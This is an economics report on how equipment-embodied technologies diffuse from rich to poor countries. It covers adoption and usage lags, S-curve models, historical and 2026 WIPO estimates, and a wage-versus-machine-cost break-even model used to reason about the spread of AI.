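# How fast technologies built into equipment have spread between countries, and what that predicts for AI

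## Technologies that travel inside equipment, and how their spread is measured

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new technology from its first users to other firms, households and countries. Economists have studied it statistically since the 1950s, and much of their work concerns the gap between rich and poor countries. This report examines how long poorer countries take to start using machines already used in rich ones, and whether artificial intelligence (AI) follows the same pattern as earlier machines.

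*How do new technologies diffuse?* (2026), from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, discusses two recent technologies that spread at very different speeds. People in virtually every country tried the chatbot ChatGPT within days of its release in November 2022, because the internet that carried it was already in place. Electric cars have taken much longer to reach new countries, because they depend on charging stations and grid capacity that somebody has to pay for and build. AI includes both software delivered over the internet and physical equipment. A chatbot user needs little more than a phone and a connection, whereas a driverless taxi has to be physically present on the street where it works.

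### Progress that arrives in new machines

A capital-embodied technology is one that people can use only through equipment that carries it, such as a machine, a network or a data centre. The idea goes back to the American economist Robert Solow. His 1957 method for measuring technical progress, which became the standard one, assumed that progress makes old and new equipment alike more productive. By 1960 he found that assumption odd, because it treated progress as "something like time-and-motion study" (quoted in Greenwood and Jovanovic, 2001, *Accounting for Growth*), a better way of organising work that leaves the tools unchanged. In his 1960 model, an improvement raises output only when somebody buys new equipment. *After "Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function"* (Solow, 2001) gives the examples of the jet engine, which could not raise productivity until airlines bought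 jet aircraft, and the numerically controlled machine tool, a metal-cutting machine that follows a program.

Greenwood and Jovanovic put the idea in one line of algebra:

change in k = q × i − d × k

Here k is a country's stock of equipment, i is what it spends on new equipment, d is the rate at which equipment wears out, and q is how much useful machinery a unit of spending buys. Technical progress is a rise in q. Because q multiplies i, a country benefits from this progress only if it buys new equipment.

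A rise in q can mean that the same machine gets cheaper or that a machine at the same price gets better. Solow pointed out that both appear in national statistics as a falling price for equipment of a given quality, so the statistics can't be used to separate them. In the United States, that price fell by about 4% a year relative to consumer goods in the decades after the Second World War. At that rate, a buyer who waits ten years pays about a third less for the same performance, so some delay may be sensible. Jones and Liu (2024), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, also distinguish equipment that automates more of the tasks people were doing from equipment that is more productive without taking over more of them.

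Solow himself conceded that for decades there was almost no evidence in the data for the embodiment idea, and he offered two reasons. When an economy grows steadily, the average age of equipment hardly changes, so statisticians have nothing to detect. Buying new machines also matters less where firms can cheaply fit new technology to old equipment, which he had heard was common in chemical engineering. A chatbot used on a phone bought years earlier is close to this second case.

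The price of a machine is also only part of the cost of adopting it. Greenwood and Jovanovic observe that society pays for an invention once, but every user has to pay for the equipment and for learning to use it. They cite an estimate by Jovanovic that these implementation costs are about 20 times the cost of research in the United States. A poor country that leaves the research to others therefore avoids only the smaller part of the cost.

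### Few countries make the machines

Most countries have to import the equipment. Eaton and Kortum (2001) report in *Trade in capital goods* that innovation is concentrated in a few advanced countries, which are also the main exporters of capital goods (machinery and other equipment used in production). Mutreja, Ravikumar and Sposi (2017) report in *Capital Goods Trade, Relative Prices, and Economic Development* that ten countries produce almost 80% of the world's capital goods. Malawi imports 14 times as much equipment as it produces, while the United States imports just over half as much as it produces. Some rich countries also depend on imports, such as Australia, which imports almost twice as much as it produces.

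This concentration makes the spread of equipment easier to measure. Few countries count the machines installed in their factories, but if a country makes hardly any equipment, trade statistics record most of what it buys. *Importing technology* (Caselli and Wilson, 2004) therefore used imports as a proxy for investment in nine categories of equipment, and found that the mix differed widely between countries. In 1995, each category made up only a few percent of equipment investment in some countries, while its highest share in any country was between 20% and 80%, depending on the category. Differences in schooling, institutions, financial development and the make-up of the economy explained a considerable part of this variation. A country with access to the world market in machinery will not necessarily buy a particular machine, because the machine is worth more where the skills and firms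 that complement it already exist.

Economists disagree about whether poor countries also pay more for equipment. Eaton and Kortum estimated trade barriers from the flows of goods between countries and concluded that equipment prices differ substantially. They attributed about 25% of the differences in productivity between countries to the relative price of equipment, and about half of that to barriers to trade. Hsieh and Klenow examined recorded prices in 2007 and found that equipment costs roughly the same in rich and poor countries, while consumer goods are cheaper in poor ones. Mutreja and colleagues accept those price records but argue that trade barriers still do harm. In their model, poor countries face higher trade costs even though equipment prices are about equal, and removing the barriers to equipment trade would cut the income gap between the richest and poorest tenth of countries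 from 28-fold to 17-fold.

That figure comes from a simulation, and its size depends on the model. Two historical cases give some support for the direction of the effect. India lowered its barriers to equipment imports in the 1990s, after which the relative price of equipment fell and investment rose. Argentina had restricted such imports after the Great Depression, and there the relative price rose and investment fell. Even if a machine has the same dollar price everywhere, a poor country has to give up more of other goods to buy it.

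Two buyers who pay the same price for a machine can still face different yearly costs if they borrow at different interest rates. A machine's yearly cost is roughly its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate of depreciation. If a machine costs US$100,000 and loses 10% of its value each year, its yearly cost is US$15,000 for a firm that borrows at 5% and US$30,000 for a firm that borrows at 20%. Mutreja and colleagues use a version of this formula but give every country the same discount rate, so their results leave out any extra cost from expensive credit.

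### Adoption lag, use intensity and usage lag

There are at least three ways to measure how far behind a country is in adopting a technology, and their results can differ by decades. Suppose there are two countries, Northland and Southland, and a Northland firm invents a welding machine and installs it in 1990. The table shows the number of these machines per 10,000 workers in each invented country.

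| Year | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | first machine | none |
| 1993 | 4 | first machine |
| 1995 | 8 | under 1 |
| 1997 | 12 | under 1 |
| 2010 | 120 | 4 |
| 2020 | 200 | 10 |

The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention anywhere and its arrival in a given country. Southland's is three years, regardless of what happens afterwards. Use intensity is how much a country uses the technology once it has arrived, relative to advanced economies. If Northland stands for those economies, Southland's use intensity in 2020 is 10 divided by 200, or 5%. The usage lag is how many years ago the leading country had the other country's current level of use. Northland passed 10 machines per 10,000 workers in about 1996, midway between the entries for 1995 and 1997, so Southland's usage lag in 2020 is 24 years.

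So Southland got the machine almost at once but is still a generation behind in using it. The measures can also move in opposite directions. Between 2010 and 2020, Southland's use intensity rose from about 3% to 5%, which looks like catching up, but its usage lag grew from 17 years to 24.

The usage lag comes from *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006), which took the United States as the leading country and compared others with it in ten technologies. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain had as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years.

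Comin and colleagues argued that the number of computers in a country matters, as well as whether it has any. At the start of this century, a third of the countries they studied used personal computers less intensively than the United States had in 1981, the year of the first IBM PC. They were replying to the economist David Weil, who reasoned that if technology explained the income gap, India would be using American techniques from a century earlier, and that this was not so, since Indian firms had computers and mobile phones.

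A usage lag can never exceed the technology's age, so lags for a recent invention are small everywhere, even where hardly anyone uses it. Comin and colleagues gave this as a reason for caution about the short lags they found for mobile phones and the internet, and it applies even more to generative AI. Lags also depend on which country is treated as the leader. In 2002, 32 of the 145 countries with data had more mobile phones per person than the United States, so a lag measured against the American record does not measure how far the other countries trailed those 32.

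Published estimates of use intensity usually involve more than the simple division above. People in rich countries buy more of nearly everything, so Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, remove the effect of income before comparing countries. They also estimate the level a country is heading towards in the long run, which may be some way from its current level. The raw gap in machines per person between a rich and a poor country will therefore normally be wider than the gap in their estimates.

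### The S-curve

Within a country, adoption tends to start slowly, speed up and then level off. Plotted against time, the share of adopters forms an S-curve, and the usual formula for it is the logistic function:

L(t) = c / (1 + e^(−(a + b × t)))

L(t) is the share of possible adopters who have the technology in year t, and e is the constant of about 2.718. The ceiling, c, is the share that will eventually adopt. The speed of adoption depends on b, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. Adoption reaches half its ceiling in the year −a/b, when it is also growing fastest.

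Suppose that 80% of a country's factories will eventually buy a machine, so c is 80%, and that a is −5 and b is 0.5. About 0.5% of factories have the machine in year 0, 6% in year 5, 40% in year 10 and 74% in year 15. Changing a to −10 moves the whole curve ten years later without changing its speed or ceiling. If c is lowered to 20% instead, adoption starts on time but levels off at 20% of factories. In the first years of diffusion, a country that starts late is hard to tell apart from one with a low ceiling, because both have few adopters.

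Economists have several explanations for the slow start. In one, firms learn about the technology from those that already have it, so word spreads slowly while few firms own it. In another, firms differ in how much the machine would cost or earn them, and those with the most to gain buy first. Under the second explanation, wages could affect when firms buy. The curve cannot show which explanation is right because, as WIPO notes, it describes past adoption without explaining what drove it.

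It also ignores depth of use, so a company with one robot counts the same as a company with a thousand. The number of machines per worker depends on both how many firms have adopted and how many machines each firm runs, and the second can matter more. Around 1910, differences in how intensively cotton mills used spindles and looms accounted for most of the productivity gap between countries, according to research by Gregory Clark that Comin and Mestieri cite.

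The S-curve often stops fitting once the measure includes depth. Comin and Mestieri report a test on 3,921 pairs of a technology and a country in which the logistic function failed in 53% of cases. The most common reason, accounting for 1,098 pairs, was that the ceiling kept rising because people went on wanting more of the technology, as with cars and personal computers. A forecast of where machines per worker will level off, made by fitting an S-curve to early figures, could fail for the same reason.

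Comin and Mestieri noticed that, on a logarithmic scale, the curves for one technology have much the same shape in every country, but are shifted to the right and downwards from the American curve. They interpret the shift to the right as the adoption lag and the shift downwards as lower use intensity. This lets them estimate when a technology arrived even where nobody recorded the first machine, provided that the data go back to the early years.

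### Which countries count as poor

The World Bank sorts countries into low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high income groups by gross national income per person in US dollars, and revises the list every 1 July. For the year to June 2027, the low-income group ends at US$1,175 and the lower-middle group at US$4,635, according to the Indian exam-preparation site Shankar IAS Parliament's *World Bank Income Classification, 2026* (2026). Jordan has just moved into the upper-middle group with US$5,260 per person, according to Jordan News' *World Bank Upgrades Jordan to Upper-Middle-Income Country Status*. Because countries change groups, a historical comparison that uses today's groups can mislead. Some countries are richer now partly because they adopted new machines early.

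Much of the research on diffusion divides countries more crudely. Comin and Mestieri count 17 rich economies, including Japan, as "Western", and group South Korea and Spain with Malawi as "non-Western". Their "non-Western" averages therefore cover a much wider range of incomes than the World Bank's low-income group.

Comparing four technologies helps test what determines how fast technologies spread. Numerically controlled machine tools and industrial robots replace labour directly, while mobile telephony mostly does not. If low wages delay adoption, the delay should be visible for machine tools and robots but largely absent for mobile phones. With the fourth technology, cloud software, customers rent equipment that is often abroad, which is also how many users get access to generative AI.

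## Adoption lags over two centuries

Few countries recorded when their first tractor or telephone arrived, so economists estimate adoption lags from statistics of later use. The three main sets of estimates share a method devised by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn and draw on the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) dataset, which the two compiled. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) lists 104 technologies in 161 countries. The yearly figures run to 2003 and, for some older technologies, start in the early nineteenth century. Some figures count equipment, such as tractors, and others count what people produced with it, such as tonnes of steel from one type of furnace.

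### Dating an arrival from the shape of a curve

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) models a technology as a series of ever better versions, each built into its own equipment. A new version raises productivity a lot when a country has only a few, and less as the country adds more. Use of the technology therefore grows fast just after it arrives and then more slowly, so the way growth slows shows how long ago the technology arrived.

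Comin and Hobijn set out the estimating equation in the 2008 version of the article. With the two values they took from other research filled in, it is:

m = b1 + y + b2 × t + b3 × [0.3 × ln(t − T) − 0.7 × (y − l)] + error

Here m, y and l are the natural logarithms of the amount of the technology in use, the country's GDP and its population. The current year is t, and the technology arrived in year T. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention.

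Economists estimate the year of arrival, T, from the term ln(t − T). This term grows by about 1/(t − T) a year, which is 0.2 in the fifth year after arrival and 0.02 in the fiftieth. A later T moves the whole curve to the right, while a lower b1, which economists use to calculate use intensity, moves it down without changing its shape.

The last term in the brackets accounts for wages. In this model, high wages raise the cost of producing with any technology and so reduce its use, but they do not affect when it arrives. The estimates therefore cannot be used to tell whether cheap labour delays the arrival of machines that replace workers.

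Comin and Hobijn first estimate b2 and b3 by fitting the equation to American data, which they consider the most reliable. They then assume that b2 and b3 are the same in every country and find the values of b1 and T that best fit each country's data.

Steam and motor ships, whose invention is dated to an American patent of 1788, illustrate the method. The best-fitting arrival years are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. In most years Argentina's tonnage grew faster than America's, and Japan's grew faster still, so the method gives them later dates. Japan's tonnage was larger than Argentina's, but that affects its b1, not its T. The curve fits Japan badly because it cannot capture the near-total destruction of the Japanese merchant fleet in the Second World War.

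These years are estimated from a fitted curve, not from records of first use, although WIPO's public summary of its own estimates describes the lag as the time to "first recorded adoption". An estimated arrival can even fall before the invention, and researchers keep such an estimate if the gap is small.

Comin and Hobijn tested the method on artificial data and recovered the true lags with an average error of about two weeks. But they had generated those data with their own model, so the test could not show whether real countries follow it. With real data, they obtained usable estimates for 836 of 1,278 technology-country pairs. The others failed mainly because the figures were too noisy, started long after the technology had arrived, or showed use accelerating when the model predicts a slowdown. This acceleration occurred in some African countries that had gone through decolonisation or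 civil war.

### Shorter lags and wider gaps in use

In their published article, Comin and Hobijn estimate an average adoption lag of 45 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries. The 2008 version gave an average of 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, so most lags were far from the average. The average lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. This rate was almost the same before and after 1950, so the acceleration began long before computers.

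Countries' relative adoption speeds also changed. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often adopted technologies from before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but they adopted newer ones about as fast as rich countries. Air passenger transport reached sub-Saharan Africa 22 years later than the average country, and air freight 33 years later. For the most recent technologies, the region was only a year or two behind the average.

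In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) applied the method to depth of use as well as arrival. Their data covered 25 technologies in 139 countries, and the average adoption lag was 42 years. To test the assumption that the curve bends the same way everywhere, they let the bend differ between countries. In 94% of cases they could not reject the hypothesis that it was the same.

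The trend lines in Comin and Mestieri (2017), a manuscript of the same article, show that poorer countries got new technologies sooner over time but used them less relative to rich countries. For a technology invented in 1820, they imply a typical adoption lag of 37 years in the 17 "Western" economies and 79 years elsewhere. That 42-year gap shrinks to 14 years for an invention of 1900 and 4 years for one of 1970. Intensity of use outside the Western group was about 55% of the Western level for an invention of 1820, and the trend line falls to about 26% for one of 1970.

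The two trends together account for 80% of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820, according to the working paper's abstract. The 2017 manuscript puts the figure at about 75%. Comin and Mestieri obtained it by feeding both trends into a model of economic growth, in which the ratio of Western to non-Western income grows 2.95-fold between 1820 and 2000. The actual ratio grew 3.9-fold. Adoption lags explain about half of the simulated divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century the lags were converging, and incomes diverged because of use intensity. If intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial level, relative incomes in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

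This accounting exercise does not explain why poorer countries used new technologies less. Comin and Mestieri looked for an answer in the technologies themselves but found none. The amount of capital a technology requires, for instance, appeared unrelated to its date of invention. The technologies with the widest gaps in use included both capital-intensive ones, such as oxygen steel furnaces, and less capital-intensive ones, such as organ transplants.

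### The 2026 estimates

Carsten Fink, Maria de las Mercedes Menéndez and Julio Raffo extended the work for WIPO in 2026. They added electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile network, which brought the total to 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years. The table shows a selection, with the range of lags excluding the fastest and slowest tenth of countries.

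| Technology | Year of invention | Countries | Average lag (years) | Range (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 25 | 117 | 35 to 171 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 29 | 51 | 9 to 91 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 73 | 49 | 19 to 71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 60 | 39 | 12 to 66 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 86 | 65 | 62 to 69 |
| Combine harvesters | 1912 | 69 | 35 | 9 to 49 |
| Oxygen steel furnaces | 1950 | 35 | 14 | 7 to 24 |
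| Personal computers | 1973 | 63 | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 21 | 37 | 36 to 38 |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 | 6 | 1 to 9 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 43 | 7 | 2 to 10 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 32 | 2 | −1 to 4 |

The lag depends more on the technology than on the country. Technology accounts for 44% of the variation and country for 14%. Another 14% is shared between the two, because the data cover different technologies in different countries, and 28% remains unexplained. (The paper's text attributes the 28% to the joint effect, but its table does not.) In the 2008 version of Comin and Hobijn's article, the shares were 54% for technology and 18% for country. For a forecast, it therefore matters more which past technologies are compared with AI than which country is chosen.

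WIPO's headline figure is that developing economies use technologies at 53% of the intensity of advanced ones, but this seems too high on the paper's own numbers. The average covers 1,275 technology-country pairs, including 347 from advanced economies, which average 100% by construction. Excluding those 347 lowers the figure to about 43%, close to the 44% that the paper reports for developing economies in a later regression. The same adjustment lowers Comin and Mestieri's corresponding figure from 47% to about 36%. "Developing" is also a broad label here, since WIPO's 17 advanced economies are the same as Comin and Mestieri's Western group.

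WIPO's trend lines imply that an invention from 1820 reached developing economies 54 years after advanced ones. The gap falls to 12 years for an invention from 1900 and to less than a year for one from 1970. The lines cross at about 1980 and, taken literally, imply that later inventions reach developing economies first. They are therefore a poor guide to new technologies, including AI.

### Weak points in the estimates

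Only 57% of WIPO's 2,233 country-technology pairs pass its quality filter, which requires a statistically significant lag and an estimated arrival no more than ten years before the invention. About 69% of pairs from advanced economies pass, against 54% from developing ones. Nearly all the estimates for personal computers pass, but only 49 of 139 for telephones and 20 of 117 for fertilizer. Short lags are also harder to distinguish from zero, so the filter may discard some of the fastest adopters.

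A more specific problem with the tractor estimates is that the start of the data limits how long the estimated lag can be. In at least 40% of the 86 countries, the lag is 69 years, the maximum. Counted from 1892, that puts the tractor's arrival in 1961, when the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's tractor statistics begin. The equation cannot give a later date because it contains the logarithm of t − T, which is undefined if the arrival year T is later than the first year of data. Fertilizer lags cluster at 51 years, which also implies arrival in 1961.

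The 37-year lag for electric cars probably has a similar origin. WIPO dates the invention to a 1973 General Motors prototype, and its data begin in 2010, 37 years later. For the three mobile generations, the median lag is also within a year of the gap between the first launch and the first year of data. These lags may partly reflect when data collection began.

The choice of invention date also has a large effect on the average lag. Comin and Mestieri date synthetic fibre from 1931 and find an average lag of 29 years, while WIPO dates it from 1924 and finds 37.

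Estimates of use intensity can differ even more between studies. For tractors, Comin and Mestieri's average is 30% of the Western level and WIPO's is 57%, although the two studies cover almost the same number of countries. For fertilizer, the averages are 38% and 95% respectively, but WIPO's covers the 20 countries that passed its filter and Comin and Mestieri's covers 92.

WIPO's evidence on recent technologies is thin. The only technologies in its data invented after 1990 are the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, and the data count people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. WIPO finds that use intensity converges for these three networks, after diverging for older inventions, but this result is about network coverage and may not apply to factory equipment. Arrival lags for the post-1990 technologies fell faster in advanced economies than in developing ones,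 the reverse of the earlier pattern. That comparison includes only 12 estimates from advanced economies, and WIPO advises caution about the result.

The paper's abstract also contradicts its table. The abstract says adoption lags have fallen to 15 years for technologies from after 2000, but the table includes only two of these, 3G and 4G, with average lags of 7 and 2 years. The abstract may be referring to all the technologies invented since 1950, which have an average lag of 16 to 17 years. Either way, 15 years is not a usable estimate for a technology of this century.

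### A check against simple counts

In *Technology and Development* (2022), Charles Kenny and George Yang of the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, extended many of the CHAT series to 2020. They compared use per person, or per hectare of farmland, without using the model or adjusting for income. The table shows average use in the poorest fifth of countries as a percentage of average use in the richest fifth.

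| Technology | Countries | First year | Last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile subscriptions | 123 | 0% (1980) | 64% (2020) |
| Internet users | 126 | 0% (1990) | 26% (2020) |
| Passenger cars | 25 | 3% (1930) | 33% (2020) |
| Fertilizer | 110 | 1.8% (1960) | 7.1% (2020) |
| Electricity consumption | 109 | 2.7% (1970) | 2.5% (2010) |
| Tractors | 42 | 4.6% (1960) | 2.5% (2010) |
| Combine harvesters | 22 | 17% (1960) | 51% (2010) |

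Kenny and Yang conclude that poor countries have caught up strongly in consumer technologies, but more slowly and only partly in production technologies. Tractors and electricity did not converge at all on this measure. Combine harvesters did, but in a sample of only 22 countries, and small samples in these data tend to overrepresent richer countries.

The counts support the finding that recent communication technologies spread unusually evenly. They do not directly test Comin and Mestieri's finding of divergence, because Kenny and Yang follow one technology over time, whereas Comin and Mestieri compare older inventions with newer ones. The gap between countries can narrow for every technology and still be wider for each new one than it was for the last. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries converged in their use of a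 typical technology at an average of 4% a year.

The counts also show that adjusting for income hides much of the gap between countries. WIPO's average intensity for electricity, which is adjusted, is 46% of the advanced level. Kenny and Yang's ratio is 2.5%, partly because they compare only the poorest and richest countries and partly because they don't adjust for income. Estimating how many machines a poor country will have requires the unadjusted figure.

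Neither CHAT nor WIPO's extension covers industrial robots, numerically controlled machine tools or cloud software. CHAT has 44 measures from health care, including the number of hip replacements, but its closest equivalents to modern factory automation are automatic looms and cotton spindles. Lags for robots, machine tools and cloud software have to come from other sources, such as counts of installed machines, trade statistics and surveys of firms.

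## Why low wages could delay a machine

Estimates of adoption lags show how late machines reached poorer countries, but not why they were late. One of the oldest explanations is that labour in those countries is cheap, so firms have less reason to replace it. The argument has four steps:

1. A firm buys a machine when the machine does a task more cheaply than workers do.
2. Workers cost less in poor countries.
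3. The cost of doing a task by machine falls over time.
4. Poor countries therefore reach the break-even point, the moment when a machine does a task as cheaply as local workers do, later than rich ones.

ChatGDP's blog post *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI* gives a stylised example of a robot that replaces one worker and costs US$50,000 a year to own and run. In Seattle the worker costs US$65,000 a year, so the robot saves the employer US$15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs US$2,000, so the robot would cost the employer an extra US$48,000. An employer in Lilongwe would therefore be right not to buy the robot, even if they knew all about it and could import it freely. If low wages are why poor countries adopt machines late, better information about the machines will not make them adopt sooner.

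### Origins of the argument

Ricardo wrote, in a chapter he added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, that machinery "can frequently not be employed until labour rises". In 1867 Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* that an employer compares the price of a machine with the wages it saves, not the amount of labour it saves. His example was an American stone-breaking machine that the English did not use because their stone-breakers earned so little that the machine would have raised costs.

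Marx also described employers adopting machines when labour became more expensive within one country. Mine owners turned to machinery after Parliament banned women and children under ten from working in mines. In parts of the woollen industry, employers replaced children with machines after the Factory Acts limited children's hours, because they would have needed two sets of children and parents refused to accept lower pay for the shorter day. These are anecdotes from a polemical book, but they have an advantage over comparisons between countries because the price of machines and the interest rate probably changed little when the law did.

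The modern debate began with the economic historian John Habakkuk's 1962 book *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century*. British engineers who toured the United States in the 1850s had been surprised to find some American industries more mechanised than their own. James and Skinner (1984), in *The Resolution of the Labor Scarcity Paradox*, summarise Habakkuk's explanation. Land was abundant, so people could earn well by farming. Manufacturers had to pay more to attract them, and the high wages gave manufacturers a reason to buy machines. Ricardo had used the same mechanism to argue the opposite, that cheap food gave American employers less reason to mechanise than English ones. Habakkuk was right that American wages were higher than British ones, in both money and real terms.

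The American case only partly supports the wage argument. Interest rates were also higher in America than in Britain, and Temin (1966) concluded from this, in *Labor Scarcity and the Problem of American Industrial Efficiency in the 1850's*, that capital was even scarcer there than labour. James and Skinner found that the United States was ahead of Britain in only a few industries, such as guns, clocks, nails and furniture, which made up 7% of its manufacturing output in 1849. These industries relied on skilled workers, and their machines worked well with America's cheap natural resources. In a simulation of the two economies, American manufacturing as a whole used less capital per worker than British manufacturing, so high wages did not lead American firms to mechanise throughout manufacturing. British firms also mechanised despite lower wages. Temin quotes Abram Hewitt, an American iron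 manufacturer who visited Britain in 1867 and reported that new rolling mills there used hydraulic cranes and employed fewer than half as many men for the same work.

*Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) applied the idea to income gaps between countries. In its model, new technologies need less labour but more capital, and only countries with high productivity adopt them, which widens the productivity gap. *Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) explains the feedback behind this result. When machines take over some tasks, workers in the remaining tasks become more productive and their wages rise, which makes more machines worth buying.

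### The break-even condition

Zeira (2005), in *Machines as Engines of Growth*, writes the firm's choice as an inequality. The firm switches to the machine when:

w / R ≥ (m − k) / l

Here w is the wage and R is the yearly cost of each dollar of capital. The machine requires m dollars of capital. The old method requires l workers and k dollars of capital, mainly tools and buildings, to produce the same output.

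Suppose a US$100,000 machine does the work of four people who together use US$20,000 worth of tools. The firm needs US$20,000 of extra capital for each worker it replaces. With 10% yearly depreciation, as in the earlier example, R is 0.15 for a firm that borrows at 5%, and the machine breaks even at a yearly wage of US$3,000. For a firm that borrows at 20%, R is 0.30 and the break-even wage is US$6,000.

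The decision to buy the machine depends only on the ratio of the wage to the cost of capital, so doubling the cost of capital discourages the purchase exactly as much as halving the wage.

This condition alone does not produce a lag, because a country whose wage is below the threshold will never buy the machine if nothing else changes. It will adopt later only if its wages rise or the machine gets cheaper.

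### From break-even to a lag

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, adds falling machine costs. In year t, the cost of doing one unit of a task by machine is:

ω × κ × e^(−λt)

Here κ is how hard the task is to automate, and λ is the yearly rate at which machine costs fall. The deployment wedge, ω, is the factor by which local conditions raise the cost of installing and running the same machine. It covers expensive finance, scarce foreign exchange, tariffs, unreliable power and a shortage of engineers.

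The alternative is to pay people. Their unit labour cost, c, is the wage divided by output per worker. A country breaks even when the two costs are equal:

ω × κ × e^(−λt) = c

Solving for t gives the year of break-even:

t = (1/λ) × ln(ω × κ / c)

The lag, D, is this year for the poorer economy (P) minus the same year for the frontier economy (F). Both face the same κ, so it cancels out:

D = (1/λ) × ln[(ωP/cP) / (ωF/cF)]

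The lag is therefore the same for easy and hard tasks. It gets longer if labour in the poorer economy is cheaper, if machines cost more to run there, or if machine costs fall more slowly.

Suppose unit labour cost in the poorer country is one fifth of the frontier's and the wedges are equal. The expression in square brackets is then 5, and its logarithm is 1.61. If machine costs fall by 5% a year, λ is −ln(0.95), or 0.0513, and the lag is 1.61/0.0513, or about 31 years. The table also shows the lag for a faster fall in machine costs and for a wedge 1.5 times as high in the poorer country.

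| Yearly fall in machine cost | Time for cost to halve | Lag with equal wedges | Lag with wedge 1.5 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 31 years | 39 years |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 7 years | 9 years |

If a machine costs five times as much as the labour it would replace, its cost has to halve about 2.3 times before it can compete. That takes three decades if each halving takes 13.5 years, but only seven years if each takes three years.

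These figures are based on constant unit labour costs. If the poorer country's unit labour cost rises by 2% a year after the frontier breaks even, the 31-year lag shrinks to about 23 years; at 5% a year, it shrinks to about 16. A fast-growing country could therefore adopt the machine much earlier than the basic formula implies.

The formula also treats every firm in a country as identical, which implies that the first machine and every later level of use come D years later in the poorer country than at the frontier. In the historical estimates, however, recent technologies arrived quickly in poorer countries but remained much less used there. One possible reason is that firms differ. A foreign-owned factory with cheap finance and well-paid staff may break even on a machine decades before a typical local firm, and one such factory is enough for the technology to arrive. The number of machines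 per worker is therefore a better test of the wage argument than the date of the first machine.

### Why wages alone mislead

Wages differ more between countries than unit labour costs do. Latham-Proença's example is an accountant in Malawi who earns perhaps a thirtieth of what an accountant in Seattle earns, but also processes fewer accounts a year. A firm considering a machine for the job needs to compare the cost per account. If the Malawian accountant processes a sixth as many accounts, each one costs a fifth as much as in Seattle, which is the gap in the worked example. Using the thirtyfold wage gap in the formula instead would give a lag of 66 years if machine costs fall 5% a year, more than double the correct figure.

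Habakkuk's argument was also about unit labour cost. Temin read one passage as referring to money wages, but a 1967 reply to him, *Labor Scarcity and the Problem of American Industrial Efficiency in the 1850's*, cites other passages in which Habakkuk compares labour cost "in terms of output".

In 1910, one New England cotton worker did as much work as 1.5 British, 2.3 German or nearly 6 Indian, Chinese, Japanese or Greek workers, according to *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (Clark, 1987). An Indian mill that paid a sixth of the New England wage would therefore have saved almost nothing on labour per yard of cloth.

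Clark ruled out differences in technology, management and training as causes of the low output, and attributed it to local culture. Gupta disputes this for India in *Work and Efficiency in Cotton Mills*. She argues that poor nutrition and living conditions may have left workers physically unable to work harder, or that both wages and effort may have been inefficiently low.

Clark's mill workers were already operating machines. If whatever lowers output per worker also lowers output per machine, it raises the deployment wedge as well as unit labour cost. If it lowers both outputs by the same factor, the two effects cancel out in the formula, and the lag is again the one implied by the raw wage gap. Unit labour cost is still the right measure of what labour costs, but a forecast also needs an estimate of how well the new machine would run in the same workplace.

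### Where the argument is weak

The argument assumes that a machine's main benefit is saving wages. *Workers, Machines and Economic Growth* (Zeira 1995), the working-paper version of Zeira's 1998 article, describes machines that "perform the same job" as the workers they replace. But many machines do a different or better job. Marx quotes a claim that the slide rest, a device that holds and guides the cutting tool on a lathe, shaped metal more accurately than any skilled hand could. If no worker can do a machine's job at any wage, cheap labour gives a firm no reason to delay buying the machine.

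Low wages delay a machine less if it brings benefits besides saving labour, as most machines probably do. Temin notes that the American inventor Oliver Evans attributed only 10% of the savings from his automated flour mill to labour, although Habakkuk counted it as mainly a labour-saving innovation. Suppose such a mill saves US$100 in a rich country, US$10 of it in wages. Where labour costs a fifth as much and the other savings are the same, it would still save US$92. If machine costs fell by 5% a year, cheap labour would delay the mill by less than two years, compared with 31 years for a machine that saves only wages.

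Export customers could further weaken the link between local wages and when factories adopt machines. A carmaker that buys parts from a factory in a poor country may insist on tolerances that only a programmed machine can meet. The factory then weighs the cost of the machine against the loss of the contract, and local wages matter little to the decision. This could bring machines to a poor country early, but mostly to its exporters.

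Habakkuk himself asked why English firms did not replace their cheap workers with English machines, which should also have been cheap because English workers built them. This problem is less serious for most poor countries today, because they import their equipment and their low wages do not make it cheaper. But it suggests that a low-wage country with its own machine industry should break even earlier than its wages alone would imply.

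How fast machine costs fall is also uncertain. If they fell at 4% a year, like post-war American equipment prices, the lag in the worked example would be 39 years even with equal wedges. But the formula uses the cost of the whole job, including installation, maintenance and power, and these may not fall as fast as the machine's price. Latham-Proença also leaves out fixed costs of adoption, such as reorganising a factory. These costs are hardest for small firms to bear, so adding them would probably lengthen the lag in countries where most firms are small.

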